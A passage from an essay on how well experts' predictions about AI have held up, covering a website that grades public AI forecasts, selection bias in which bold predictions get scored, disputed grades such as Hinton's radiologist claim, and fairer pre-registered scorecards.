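The advantage is hard to find over longer periods. Simon, Minsky and their colleagues knew the most about AI in the 1960s. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of their sharpest critics, argued in 1965 that their methods would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser expected to dislike Dreyfus's original report but found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly answered it at the time. They knew what their programs could do, but could infer little from that about how hard the remaining problems would be.

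Insiders can be wrong about the near future too. Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. He may have been generalizing from his own programmers, who use AI all day.

### Who gets onto a scorecard

The Ledger, a website that grades public predictions about AI, had listed 12 predictions and settled five by August 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 came true. The other four that were settled proved wrong. They were Amodei's prediction about code, Musk's for the end of 2025, one by Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and one by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about radiologists.

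The success rate of one in five may not represent AI predictions in general, because the site, by its own description, logs "the loudest public predictions". The Archive is even more selective. It sorts its entries into "closed (falsified)" and "open", with no category for predictions that came true, so its success rate can only be zero.

Journalists and people who score predictions both favor bold claims because such claims are easy to find and name a date, and because readers enjoy seeing a famous person fail. Cautious predictions, such as that AGI probably won't arrive next year, rarely make headlines.

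This selection can have a large effect even if forecasters are unbiased. Suppose a hundred people estimate the year of AGI, their errors follow a bell curve centered on the right answer, and a typical error is five years. On average, the earliest estimate will be about twelve and a half years too early. If reporters quote only that estimate, the public will conclude that the whole field exaggerates.

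Some of the Ledger's grades are also questionable. In 2016 Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The Ledger counts this prediction as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase is a good reason to reject his advice about training but a poor test of his claim about ability, since a hospital can keep its radiologists even if a program reads scans better. The verdict on Altman is debatable too, since coding agents became everyday tools in 2025.

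A record of predictions is fairer when its list of questions is fixed before anyone knows the answers. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) is the first of Brooks's yearly reviews of predictions he had published a year earlier about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. He grades his own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but readers can see which ones he has to grade. Murphy and colleagues complain that public debates about AI rarely produce precise forecasts that could turn out false, and their panel has been collecting such forecasts every month.

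The next large batch of answers from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030. It includes whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance. If he hasn't, both groups will score almost perfectly, at 0.0001 and 0.0081. If he has, they will score 0.98 and 0.83.
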